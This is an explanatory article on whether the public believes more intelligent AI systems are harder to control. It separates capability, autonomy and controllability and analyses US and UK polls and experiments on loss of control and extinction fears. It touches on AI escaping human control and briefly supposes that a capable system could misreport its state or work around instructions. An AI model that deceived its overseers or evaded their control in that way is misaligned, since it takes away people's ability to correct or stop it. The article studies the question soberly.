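# Public beliefs about whether smarter machines are harder to control

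## What is the belief that smarter machines are harder to control?

Many people who do not work on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that as AI systems become more intelligent, they will act more on their own and be harder to override or switch off. The worry is older than modern AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, traces fears of losing control back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

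The belief combines several claims about a machine's intelligence, autonomy and controllability. A person can accept some of these claims without accepting the others.

### Three properties that can come apart

A machine's intelligence is how well it solves problems and reaches goals across many tasks. AI researchers often call this "capability". Autonomy is how much a system acts, and sets or changes its goals, without human instruction. Controllability is how far people can direct, correct, override or switch off a system.

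How capable a machine is, how independently it runs and how easily people can control it are separate properties. A pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic, but it does nothing until someone presses a key and stops working when its owner removes the battery. A thermostat has almost no problem-solving skill, yet it runs the heating for years without anyone touching it, and anyone can turn it down. If the wire between the thermostat and the boiler is cut while the boiler is firing, nobody can correct the system from the hallway, even though it is still very unintelligent.

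The three properties are separate, but they are easy to confuse because AI agents (software that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code) tend to combine them. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and argue that it is a design choice. As an example, they describe five versions of a research assistant with the same model, tools and environment, ranging from one where the user does the planning and calls on the agent for help to one where the user only observes. They also describe an agent with little capability but high autonomy, which can use only a calculator but processes sums in the background all day without supervision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same idea to organisations, proposing that an agent's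 capability should inform but not determine how much autonomy they allow it.

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives a fairly precise engineering definition of controllability. The system must be able to show its state to a controller, and it must be able to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system is "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. The listed causes include ordinary ones, such as a communication failure or a shortage of resources. Neither condition involves intelligence. Someone who believes smarter machines are harder to control would reply that intelligence can undermine both conditions, because a capable enough system could misreport its state or find a way around an instruction. That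 is reasonable, but it is a claim about how such systems will behave, and it needs evidence.

Autonomy has the least settled meaning of the three words. ISO/IEC (2022) reserves it for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without external oversight, so a thermostat is automated but not autonomous. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) ties autonomy to whether anyone retains authority over the system. A self-driving car whose owner picks the destination and can override the trip is therefore "delegated", even if it is advertised as autonomous. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, use the word to mean the capacity to self-govern. They point out that stories about AI tend to confuse it with sentience, the capacity to sense and feel.

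These differences change results. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers and distinguished six meanings of "autonomy" across the field. They found that 238 of the papers used the word only as a label, with no definition stated or implied. They point to one study in which more autonomy made people trust a robot more and another in which it made them trust it less. They attribute this to the first study measuring how little a human intervened and the second measuring the robot's cognitive abilities.

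Autonomy and control are linked almost by definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that higher autonomy comes only with less frequent or weaker outside direction. The link between intelligence and autonomy is much looser and depends on what people choose to hand over to machines. Specialists also blur the distinction between the two. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on tests of capability.

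### The steps of the belief

Written out in full, the belief has four steps:

1. AI will become smarter than people.
2. Smarter AI will act more on its own.
3. Such AI will be harder to correct or stop.
4. Harm will follow.

Someone who expects progress to stall rejects the first step, but may still think the other steps would follow if progress continued. A reader convinced by Feng and colleagues could accept the first step but doubt the second, since a company can build a highly intelligent system that waits for approval before acting, though whether companies will want to is more a question about business than about machines. Others expect smart, independent AI but reject the third step. Some of the experts Bengio and colleagues describe expect monitoring to catch and prevent dangerous behaviour. Someone could also accept the first three steps but deny the fourth, believing that a wise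 enough machine would do less damage than the people who had lost control of it.

The worry also doesn't have to start at step one. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose some control to AI far less capable than superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), and that this has long been possible.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a severe loss of control requires three things: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity in those systems to use those capabilities in ways that undermine control, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity. Only the first concerns intelligence, but the everyday belief tends to assume that the other two come with it. This is partly true of deployment, since a more capable system is more useful and people have more reason to give it passwords,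 money and permissions. Bengio and colleagues also describe economic and competitive pressures on those decisions. To the extent that people give smarter AI more access, their decisions are part of the reason it is harder to control.

### The level claim and the slope claim

"We will lose control of AI" is a claim about a level. It predicts that controllability will at some point fall below what people need. "The smarter AI gets, the harder it is to control" is a claim about a slope, that is, about how controllability changes as intelligence rises. In symbols, let *C*(*I*) be the controllability of a system with intelligence *I*, and let *C*\* be the least controllability that still lets people correct or stop it. Then:

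- the slope claim is that *C*(*I*) falls as *I* rises;
- the level claim is that *C*(*I*) < *C*\* for some system that people will build and run.

Neither claim implies the other. *C*(*I*) might fall so gently that it never reaches *C*\*, or developers might stop before it does. Even if smarter systems were easier to control, people could lose control of a mediocre one because they connected it to a power grid and forgot to build an override. Controllability also depends on safeguards. If engineers improve the safeguards as fast as the systems improve, control may look no harder from year to year, even though extra intelligence alone makes it harder. People who argue about the slope claim are sometimes discussing different slopes, one with safeguards held fixed and the other with safeguards improving over time.

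Most polls ask only about the level, which is understandable because a question about one future event takes one line and yields one percentage. A slope question has to ask respondents to compare a less intelligent AI with a more intelligent one. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 1,872 survey items from 218 studies. Most of the public opinion questions in the database ask about AI in general, which gives respondents no second system to compare. One exception to this pattern is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which asked participants how far they agreed that people may find AI systems harder to override as the technology advances.

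A high score on a level question is therefore weak evidence about the slope, because the respondent may be thinking of careless companies or criminals rather than the machine's intelligence.

### Who loses control, and of what

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The looser sense, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, fits the general public's belief better.

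Misuse, unlike loss of control, is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends. A chatbot that writes convincing scam emails at a fraudster's request is under the fraudster's control. Misuse could lead to loss of control if someone instructed an AI system to evade all oversight. In most cases, though, the two are separate, and a person who fears misuse can think that AI becomes more dangerous as it gets smarter but will still obey perfectly. Answers to a survey question about whether advanced AI is "dangerous" do not distinguish between the two fears.

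Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to shape the world as people want. Suppose every bank uses AI to decide on loans, and each system has a working off switch. Each system is under control, but if no bank can afford to turn its system off while its rivals keep theirs running, the public may have little say in how lending works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds of case under loss of control: people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The slope claim is mostly about the active kind. Extending it to the passive kind would require a different argument, probably that people delegate more to systems that perform better.

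### Reading surveys and experiments

The first thing to check in a poll is who answered. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being selected. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for pay. Pollsters can set quotas or weight the answers so that an opt-in sample matches the population on age, sex or education, but this does not guarantee that it matches on attitudes to technology. Among 112 studies of opinion on AI for which Dreksler and colleagues report the sampling method, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or adjustments, and 43% used online samples with neither.

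Strictly speaking, the margin of error assumes random selection. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) for a sample of *n* people, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 respondents. For a subgroup of 250 it is about 6 points, so small gaps between groups such as young and old respondents are often just chance. The formula also doesn't account for bad data. The Pew Research Center found that 4–7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers that systematically skewed positive. Software can now fill in questionnaires too. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested AI agents on a survey written for people about their trust in AI and their use of it.

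Wording matters at least as much. Agreement bias is the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Someone who agrees with "advanced AI will be harder to override" out of habit or politeness counts as a believer in the slope claim. Researchers can reduce the problem by wording half the statements the other way round, or by asking people to choose between two opposing statements. Only 11% of the questions in the database let people say that they do not know, which is a serious gap because many respondents have never considered the subject.

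If people who rate AI as more intelligent also tend to rate it as harder to control, the correlation could have several explanations. The first opinion might cause the second, or a general unease about technology might produce both. Agreement bias can also create the correlation by itself, because people who tend to agree with survey statements will agree with both.

A vignette experiment deals with much of this. Researchers write several versions of a short description, give each version to a randomly chosen group, and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, they should differ on average only in the text they read. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses this method to vary an AI's autonomy while keeping its efficacy, generality and goal complexity the same. Applied to intelligence, the method comes close to measuring how much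 harder people think machines are to control as they get smarter. One weakness is that readers told only that an AI is very intelligent may assume it is also independent, and researchers have to ask about both to find out.

Two numbers summarise most of these results. The correlation coefficient *r* runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means two scores rise together in a perfect straight line. Its square gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, so *r* = 0.3 corresponds to 9%. At *r* = 0.3, if the scores follow bell curves, about 60% of people above the middle on one question will also be above the middle on the other, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

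The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If one group averages 3.5 on a five-point scale, the other averages 3.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For *r*, the corresponding values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap a lot. When *d* = 0.5, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other about 64% of the time.

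## How many people expect AI to escape human control?

When asked directly, between half and two-thirds of Americans have said they expect people to be unable to control AI. Answers about human extinction vary far more, from a typical estimate of a 1% chance to a majority calling it likely. The polls are good evidence that the worry is common, but weaker evidence of how firmly people hold it. Hardly any include a question about whether AI gets harder to control as it gets smarter.

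### The polls of September 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

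Even if everyone who chose autonomous agents in the second result was also concerned about survival, they would make up only 33 of the 73 points in the first. The remaining points, at least 40, must come from people who were more concerned about human users or who picked neither danger. So more than half of the people concerned about survival did not choose AI acting on its own as the greater danger.

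They may still take the possibility seriously, since asking which danger is greater doesn't measure the size of either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a poll from the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Many people seem to fear both misuse and autonomous AI, but misuse more.

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. At least a moderate risk was seen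 by 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's. Because the question was about what AI *could* do, some of the 17% may have meant that disaster is almost certain to happen, and others only that it is almost certainly possible.

These polls were taken at an unusual time. Quinnipiac University Poll mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and The Express Tribune notes that prominent industry figures had been calling for slower development. People might give less worried answers to the same questions when there are fewer such warnings.

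None of these questions mentions control, either, and AI that obeys every order could still threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll in October, the vast majority of US adults said it was highly important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Groves, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People can hold this preference whether or not they expect control to fail.

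### Questions about control itself

At least four American polls have asked about control directly. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) lists three. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* gives the results of the fourth, which YouGov ran for Yahoo.

| Date | Pollster and sample | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2021 | Stevens Institute of Technology and Morning Consult | "humans won't be able to control AI" | 51% likely |
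| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, 4,415 adults | AI will have "unpredictable consequences that we ultimately won't be able to control" | 67% agree |
| August 2023 | Axios/Morning Consult, 2,203 adults | "a threshold in the evolution of AI after which humans cannot take back control" | 65% yes (21% definitely, 44% probably) |
| 23–27 October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 adults | AI becoming "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore" | 63% somewhat or very likely |

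The four questions in the table are about different things, so the results don't show a rise from 51% to the mid-sixties. The Reuters/Ipsos statement is about the consequences of AI rather than the systems themselves. Someone who thinks nobody will be able to stop deepfakes or job losses could agree with it and still believe that every AI system will have a working off switch. The Axios question is the most specific of the four, and people who answered yes typically expected the threshold within five years, or by 2028.

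The Stevens survey also shows that being concerned about an outcome is different from thinking it likely. In the survey, 67% of respondents were concerned about AI "becoming uncontrollable", but only 51% thought it likely that humans won't be able to control it. At least 16% were therefore concerned about something they did not call likely, which is reasonable. Polls about concern will therefore usually give higher numbers than polls about expectations, and most of the headline figures, including the 73%, are about concern.

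Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI can vary widely with the format of the question. AI Impacts lists two online polls from 2023, each with over 2,000 American respondents. In March, Public First asked about the risk that an advanced AI causes human extinction in the next hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In June, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that the development of AI will lead to extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. The periods were similar, but Public First offered six options, of which 1% was the third-lowest. People who have never thought about the probability may well take the middle of the list as a hint about what is reasonable.

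Answers are even higher when polls don't ask people for a number. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), 48% were concerned that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The 53% is hard to interpret because "somewhat likely" has no agreed meaning. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 15% and also call it "somewhat likely" without being inconsistent.

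### How intelligent people expect AI to become

Most US adults have for some years accepted the first step of the belief, that AI will become smarter than people or already has. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how likely it was that AI will "eventually become more intelligent than people", and 57% thought it likely, 23% thought it unlikely and 6% thought it had already happened. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 US adult citizens whether any technology will become more intelligent than people, and 46% thought it likely, 23% thought it unlikely and 19% thought it had already happened.

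The newer question is about technology in general, so the comparison is loose. The share who expect smarter machines or think they already exist is nearly the same in the two polls (63% and 65%), but the polls differ in how many think they already exist. The views of the 19% who think so are relevant to the slope claim, but the poll doesn't show whether they are reassured that people can still switch the technology off or think control has started to slip.

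Expectations about timing also look fairly steady. Public First found that 55% of Americans believe AI will reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. Respondents to the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey expected much faster progress, with median estimates of two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The researchers deliberately left these terms undefined. People often use "AGI" to mean roughly human-level AI, so the three-year gap between those two estimates suggests that many respondents were guessing what the terms meant.

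People give much more modest answers about particular jobs. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens to compare AI with people who do various things professionally, both now and a decade from now. The list had 22 tasks, and each respondent saw a random 15 of them. These are the shares who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than professionals:

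| Task | Now | A decade from now |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Predicting weather patterns | 33% | 40% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

No more than half of respondents expected AI to be better than professionals at any one of the 22 tasks, even in ten years. More surprisingly, respondents as a group expected very little change. The share who expected AI to be better at translation in ten years was two points lower than the share who thought it already was, a difference well within the margin of error.

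Although 65% think that AI is or will be more intelligent than people, only 14% expect it to be better at running a business. This may be because many people take "intelligent" to mean "knows a lot". In another 2026 poll, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was better than humans at answering questions that require factual knowledge, and 18% thought it was worse. For questions that require complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% thought it was worse. A machine that knows a lot but can't run a business is not an obvious threat to human control. People who have such a machine in mind when they agree that AI will be "more intelligent" have not accepted the first step of the belief in the sense that matters for the later steps.

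### Two majorities that do not fit together

The Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 shows how unreliable these answers can be. Android Central reports that 61% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will continue to improve but "will never surpass human intelligence". In the same poll, 64% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will become able to do every intellectual task that people can do.

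Since 61% and 64% add up to 125%, at least 25% of respondents must have called both statements likely. By the same arithmetic, at least 24% thought it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become so intellectually advanced that humans lose control of it.

Agreement bias alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a share *a* of respondents call every statement likely, while everyone else treats the first two statements as opposites and calls exactly one likely. The two percentages then add up to 100% + *a*, so *a* is 25%. The remaining respondents split almost evenly, 48% to 52%. The same correction for the poll's other items is to subtract 25 points and divide by 0.75. It lowers the share who expect humans to lose control of AI from 63% to about 51%, and the share who expect AI to destroy humanity from 53% to about 37%.

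This correction is only an illustration, because the two statements aren't strict opposites. AI could match people at every intellectual task and never go further, and someone who expects that would call both statements likely without any bias. But the correction does show that a fairly ordinary amount of careless agreement would be enough to turn a minority who expect AI to destroy humanity into an apparent majority.

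Sentience Institute polling provides more direct evidence that the direction of a question matters. It found that 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. If wording had no effect, at most 29% would have opposed it. This eight-point discrepancy is much smaller than 25 points, so agreement bias probably doesn't fully explain the October result.

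Vague wording could account for much of the rest. "Human intelligence" might mean the ability to pass exams, or it might include wisdom, humour and understanding other people. A respondent could easily switch between these meanings from one statement to the next. The answer scale is vague too. If "somewhat likely" means a chance of 40% or more, a person who thinks the odds are about even can honestly call both an event and its opposite somewhat likely.

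A survey can find majority support for two seemingly opposed statements even when people answer consistently. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. At least a fifth agreed with both, which is consistent because a technology can surprise people in good and bad ways. On two statements that do conflict, 45.4% agreed that AI will make life better for the average person and 34.9% agreed that it will make life worse. Those figures add up to less than 100%, so they give no sign that people agreed with everything.

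People's answers about AI are partly stable over time. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a probability-based panel that answered the same questions in February–March and again in June–July 2026. The correlation between people's two answers about the expected impact of AI on the United States over ten years was 0.64. Most people who were pessimistic in the first round were still pessimistic in the second, but many had moved at least a little. Answers about losing control of a superintelligent machine would probably be less stable, because nobody has seen one and the question is harder, but the panel had no question that could confirm this.

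### Is the belief growing?

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. The best series on catastrophe comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, in a sample of 20,810. In November 2023, the figure was 43%, from 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs reports 36% for the poll of 27 November to 3 December 2024, which had 1,110 respondents. YouGov (2025) recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in late June, from 1,112 respondents.

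Concern fell for more than a year and a half after the spring of 2023, then rose most of the way back. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June 2025 poll, so the margin for a difference between two polls of that size is √2 times as large, or about 5.7 points. The ten-point fall from April 2023 to the end of 2024 is well above that margin, but the six-point rise between March and June 2025 is only just above it. These polls give little evidence that concern grew steadily up to the middle of 2025.

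Concern may well have risen, but adding the 73% from September 2026 to this series can't show that, because Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. That is a much lower bar than whether AI will end the human race. Results can differ even when the wording is almost the same. In 2023 the Sentience Institute found that 52% were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race, compared with 46% in YouGov's April poll and 43% in its November poll.

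Over a longer period, worry about AI did rise. Monmouth University asked about AI as a threat to human existence in 2015 and again in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. According to AI Impacts, the share of people who were worried rose from 44% to 55%, while the share who were not fell from 55% to 44%.

Worry about jobs has recently grown faster. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, with the largest drop among young adults. Some of the rise in reported fear of AI may therefore reflect a broader dissatisfaction with AI that has little to do with control.

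YouGov has asked people in both Britain and the United States to choose up to three things they think are most likely to cause human extinction. In Britain, YouGov reports that 5% chose robots or AI in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. The figure rose to 17% in 2023, making AI the only cause on the list whose share increased over those 15 months. In the United States, 16% chose it in YouGov's (2025) poll of 1,128 adult citizens on 14–16 August 2025. The results in the two countries look very similar, though the polls are about two years apart.

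In Britain, worries about AI's more immediate effects are more common than the expectation that it will escape human control. King's College London found that 57% of the British public think AI will lead to widespread unemployment, and 22% think it will eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest.

### Where loss of control ranks among other worries

Loss of control is a common worry but seldom the main one. The most detailed ranking comes from *Study Report*, by Travis M. on the website Clearer Thinking. In an October 2025 survey, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, and job losses fourth.

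Two of the 16 items correspond to the two kinds of loss of control. Ceding more and more control to AI, the passive kind, came seventh. Superintelligence, which the survey described as an AI that surpasses humans in all domains and gains the power to shape civilisation, came thirteenth. The top three are all forms of misuse, in which people use AI to deceive, rob or oppress others. This fits the 52% to 33% result in the Quinnipiac poll.

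The exact positions in the middle of the list don't mean much. The top three items were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve, but a sample of 403 people was too small to separate many neighbouring items. Superintelligence came thirteenth, but its average rating was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as was the average for every other item except the possibility that AI systems themselves might suffer.

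Perhaps more importantly, people who worried about one thing tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between any two of the 16 concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This is evidence of the general unease that can make two separate beliefs about AI look connected.

Larger polls rank concerns in a similar order. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 63% of Americans were *very* concerned about misleading deepfakes and 50% about growing dependence on technology, but only 16% were very concerned about AI ending the human race. When YouGov asked about technology in general in early 2026, 84% were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 83% about privacy, compared with 41% about a technology causing human extinction. In the Fox News poll described in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), 63%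 of voters said that AI hurts privacy and 56% said that it hurts job creation.

Some surveys leave out loss of control, so it can't be ranked against other concerns. In June–July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether AI would have a good or bad impact over ten years in 13 areas, which did not include control of AI systems. In that survey, 69% expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of online news. A question about control would have provided a better estimate than most of the polls above, because the panel is a probability sample.

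AI also ranks fairly low among possible causes of extinction. In the August 2025 poll, 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 to choose the *most* likely cause, just 4% chose AI, according to AI Impacts. People answering these questions have to compare AI with other dangers, and the shares choosing AI are far below the 73%. Both results can be accurate, because a person can be somewhat concerned about AI and still think four or five other things are more likely to kill everyone.

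However, forced choices have their own distortions. In the *Politico* poll, Harris voters were more worried than Trump voters about AI destroying humanity. In the August 2025 poll, more Trump voters (18%) than Harris voters (14%) chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. This is probably because 60% of Harris voters used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Trump voters, so Harris voters had fewer choices left for other causes.

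Whether older or younger people worry more about AI also depends on the question. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group that favours caution about AI, found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were concerned, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In the August 2025 poll, 21% of adults under 30 chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11% of the oldest group.

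### Do any of these polls test the slope claim?

Nearly all of these questions are about whether AI will escape human control or about harm in general. Three come closer to measuring the belief that control gets harder as AI gets smarter, but none really tests it.

The closest is the Yahoo/YouGov item about AI becoming "so intellectually advanced" that humans can't control it, which 63% called likely. It at least gives intelligence as the reason for the loss of control, but it combines two predictions in one statement. Someone who says "unlikely" may think that AI will never get that advanced, or that it will and people will control it anyway. Only the second view rejects the claim that smarter machines are harder to control. Respondents also saw a statement that AI will become so intellectually advanced that it helps to cure cancer and stop climate change, which 60% called likely. People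 can consistently expect both outcomes, but because the results are so close, it's possible that many were mainly agreeing that AI will become very advanced.

The threshold in the Axios question implies that control is possible before some point in AI's development and impossible after it, which roughly matches the slope and level claims combined. But the question's phrase "the evolution of AI" covers more than intelligence, and could include AI spreading into every power station and bank without any single system getting smarter.

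The Stevens survey had separate questions about intelligence and control, which is better than combining them. 52% thought it likely that AI will become smarter than humans, and 51% that humans won't be able to control it. These totals don't show how many people gave both answers, which could be anywhere from 3% to 51% of respondents. Nearly everyone who expects smarter AI might also expect humans to lose control of it, or that fear might come almost entirely from people who don't expect AI to become smarter than humans.

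Cross-tabulating the two answers would narrow this down, though agreement bias and general worry would both inflate the overlap. A cleaner test would be a vignette experiment that asked half of the respondents how easily people could switch off an AI about as intelligent as a typical adult, and asked the other half the same question about an AI far more intelligent than any human. Each respondent would answer only one question.

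## Do people fear a machine's intelligence or its independence?

People who say a highly intelligent AI would be hard to switch off could be reacting to its intelligence or to the independence they assume comes with it. The few surveys and experiments that separate the two mostly link perceived threat to independence rather than intelligence. The effects of independence are fairly small, though, and hardly any of these studies measured how controllable people thought an AI would be.

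### Robots that can ignore an order

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. One group learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other that they could only follow commands. The first group rated robots in general as more threatening, both to jobs, resources and safety ("realistic" threats) and to human identity and uniqueness ("identity" threats). They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and opposed robotics research more strongly. Both kinds of perceived threat statistically accounted for part of that opposition, and realistic threats often accounted for more of it.

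Złotowski and colleagues found that people feel threatened by robots that act alone and can refuse orders, but their video varied both traits at once, so their design can't separate the effects. A machine can act without instructions and still be obedient, like a thermostat that anyone can turn down, but a robot that can disregard commands is less controllable by definition. The ability to refuse orders may have mattered a lot, since being unable to stop a machine is a large part of what people fear.

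### Robots that outperform people

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had varied ability instead. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed each of 311 Americans one of four short documentary-style films that included an interview with a robot. Two films featured Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothing that replicates its engineer, and two featured NAO, which has a human shape but is easy to tell apart from a person. Some viewers heard that the new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while the rest heard only that the robots could do these things.

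| Average rating | Android, can do the tasks | Android, outperforms humans | NAO, can do the tasks | NAO, outperforms humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat (1–7) | 4.33 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 4.25 |
| Identity threat (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.56 | 3.74 | 3.65 |
| Support for robotics research (1–10) | 5.94 | 5.12 | 5.21 | 5.85 |

Superior ability made the android seem more threatening on both measures, with effect sizes of about *d* = 0.4, and reduced support for research. It made no clear difference for the NAO robot, where the small differences were in the reassuring direction. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, ability had no effect on its own.

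Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may see a capable but machine-like robot as functional and so assume that humans control it, but they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, being told that a machine outperforms humans is not enough to make people doubt that they can control it. Most of the AI that people use has no body, so the result for NAO is probably more relevant than the one for the android. However, a chatbot that talks like a person is humanlike in another way.

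This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all of the viewers saw a robot that could play chess and solve problems. The study compared a capable robot with a more capable one, whose extra abilities included tennis. A bigger difference in purely mental ability might have had a bigger effect.

People's opposite reactions can also cancel out, leaving an average effect near zero. Grundke et al. (2024) ran two online experiments, with 391 and 617 participants, in which people read about a robot with or without complex, humanlike mental abilities. The more negative people's existing attitudes towards robots were, the more averse they were to the robot with these abilities relative to the one without. Extra ability may mainly worry people who are already wary of robots.

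Some abilities seem to unsettle people more generally. In two experiments in Grundke's doctoral dissertation, with 335 and 536 participants, people found mind-reading robots eerie. They were less averse to robots that read emotions, which people are used to doing themselves. These results held across personality types. But a person can find a machine eerie without thinking it would be hard to turn off.

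### A survey that measured both traits

*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of intelligence and autonomy. The researchers were mainly interested in conspiracy theories about AI, which they divide into two types. In one, powerful people secretly use AI to monitor or manipulate everyone else, and in the other, AI itself is trying to control humanity. They first surveyed 300 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online panel.

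The survey used separate scales to measure how intelligent and how autonomous people think AI is. In a typical intelligence item, participants rated AI's ability to solve problems on a scale from far worse than humans' to far better. In a typical autonomy item, they judged whether AI could operate without any human help. Two more scales covered transparency (whether AI's decisions are easy to understand) and interdependence (the researchers' term for how far the interests of AI and its users coincide). Participants also rated how threatened they felt by AI, personally and on behalf of society.

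People who thought AI was more intelligent also tended to think it was more autonomous (*r* = 0.42). Perceived autonomy correlated moderately with perceived threat to society (*r* = 0.28), but perceived intelligence barely did (*r* = 0.05). The intelligence scale was slightly noisier than the autonomy scale, but correcting for that leaves the correlation between intelligence and threat at about 0.05.

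Because the two traits overlap, the next step is to compare people who see AI as equally autonomous but differ in how intelligent they think it is. A partial correlation does this statistically. Zhao and colleagues don't report partial correlations between these traits and threat, but the simple correlations in their paper are enough to calculate them. With *I* for intelligence, *A* for autonomy and *T* for threat to society, the formula is:

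*r*(*I*,*T* given *A*) = [*r*(*I*,*T*) − *r*(*I*,*A*) × *r*(*A*,*T*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*I*,*A*)²) × (1 − *r*(*A*,*T*)²)]

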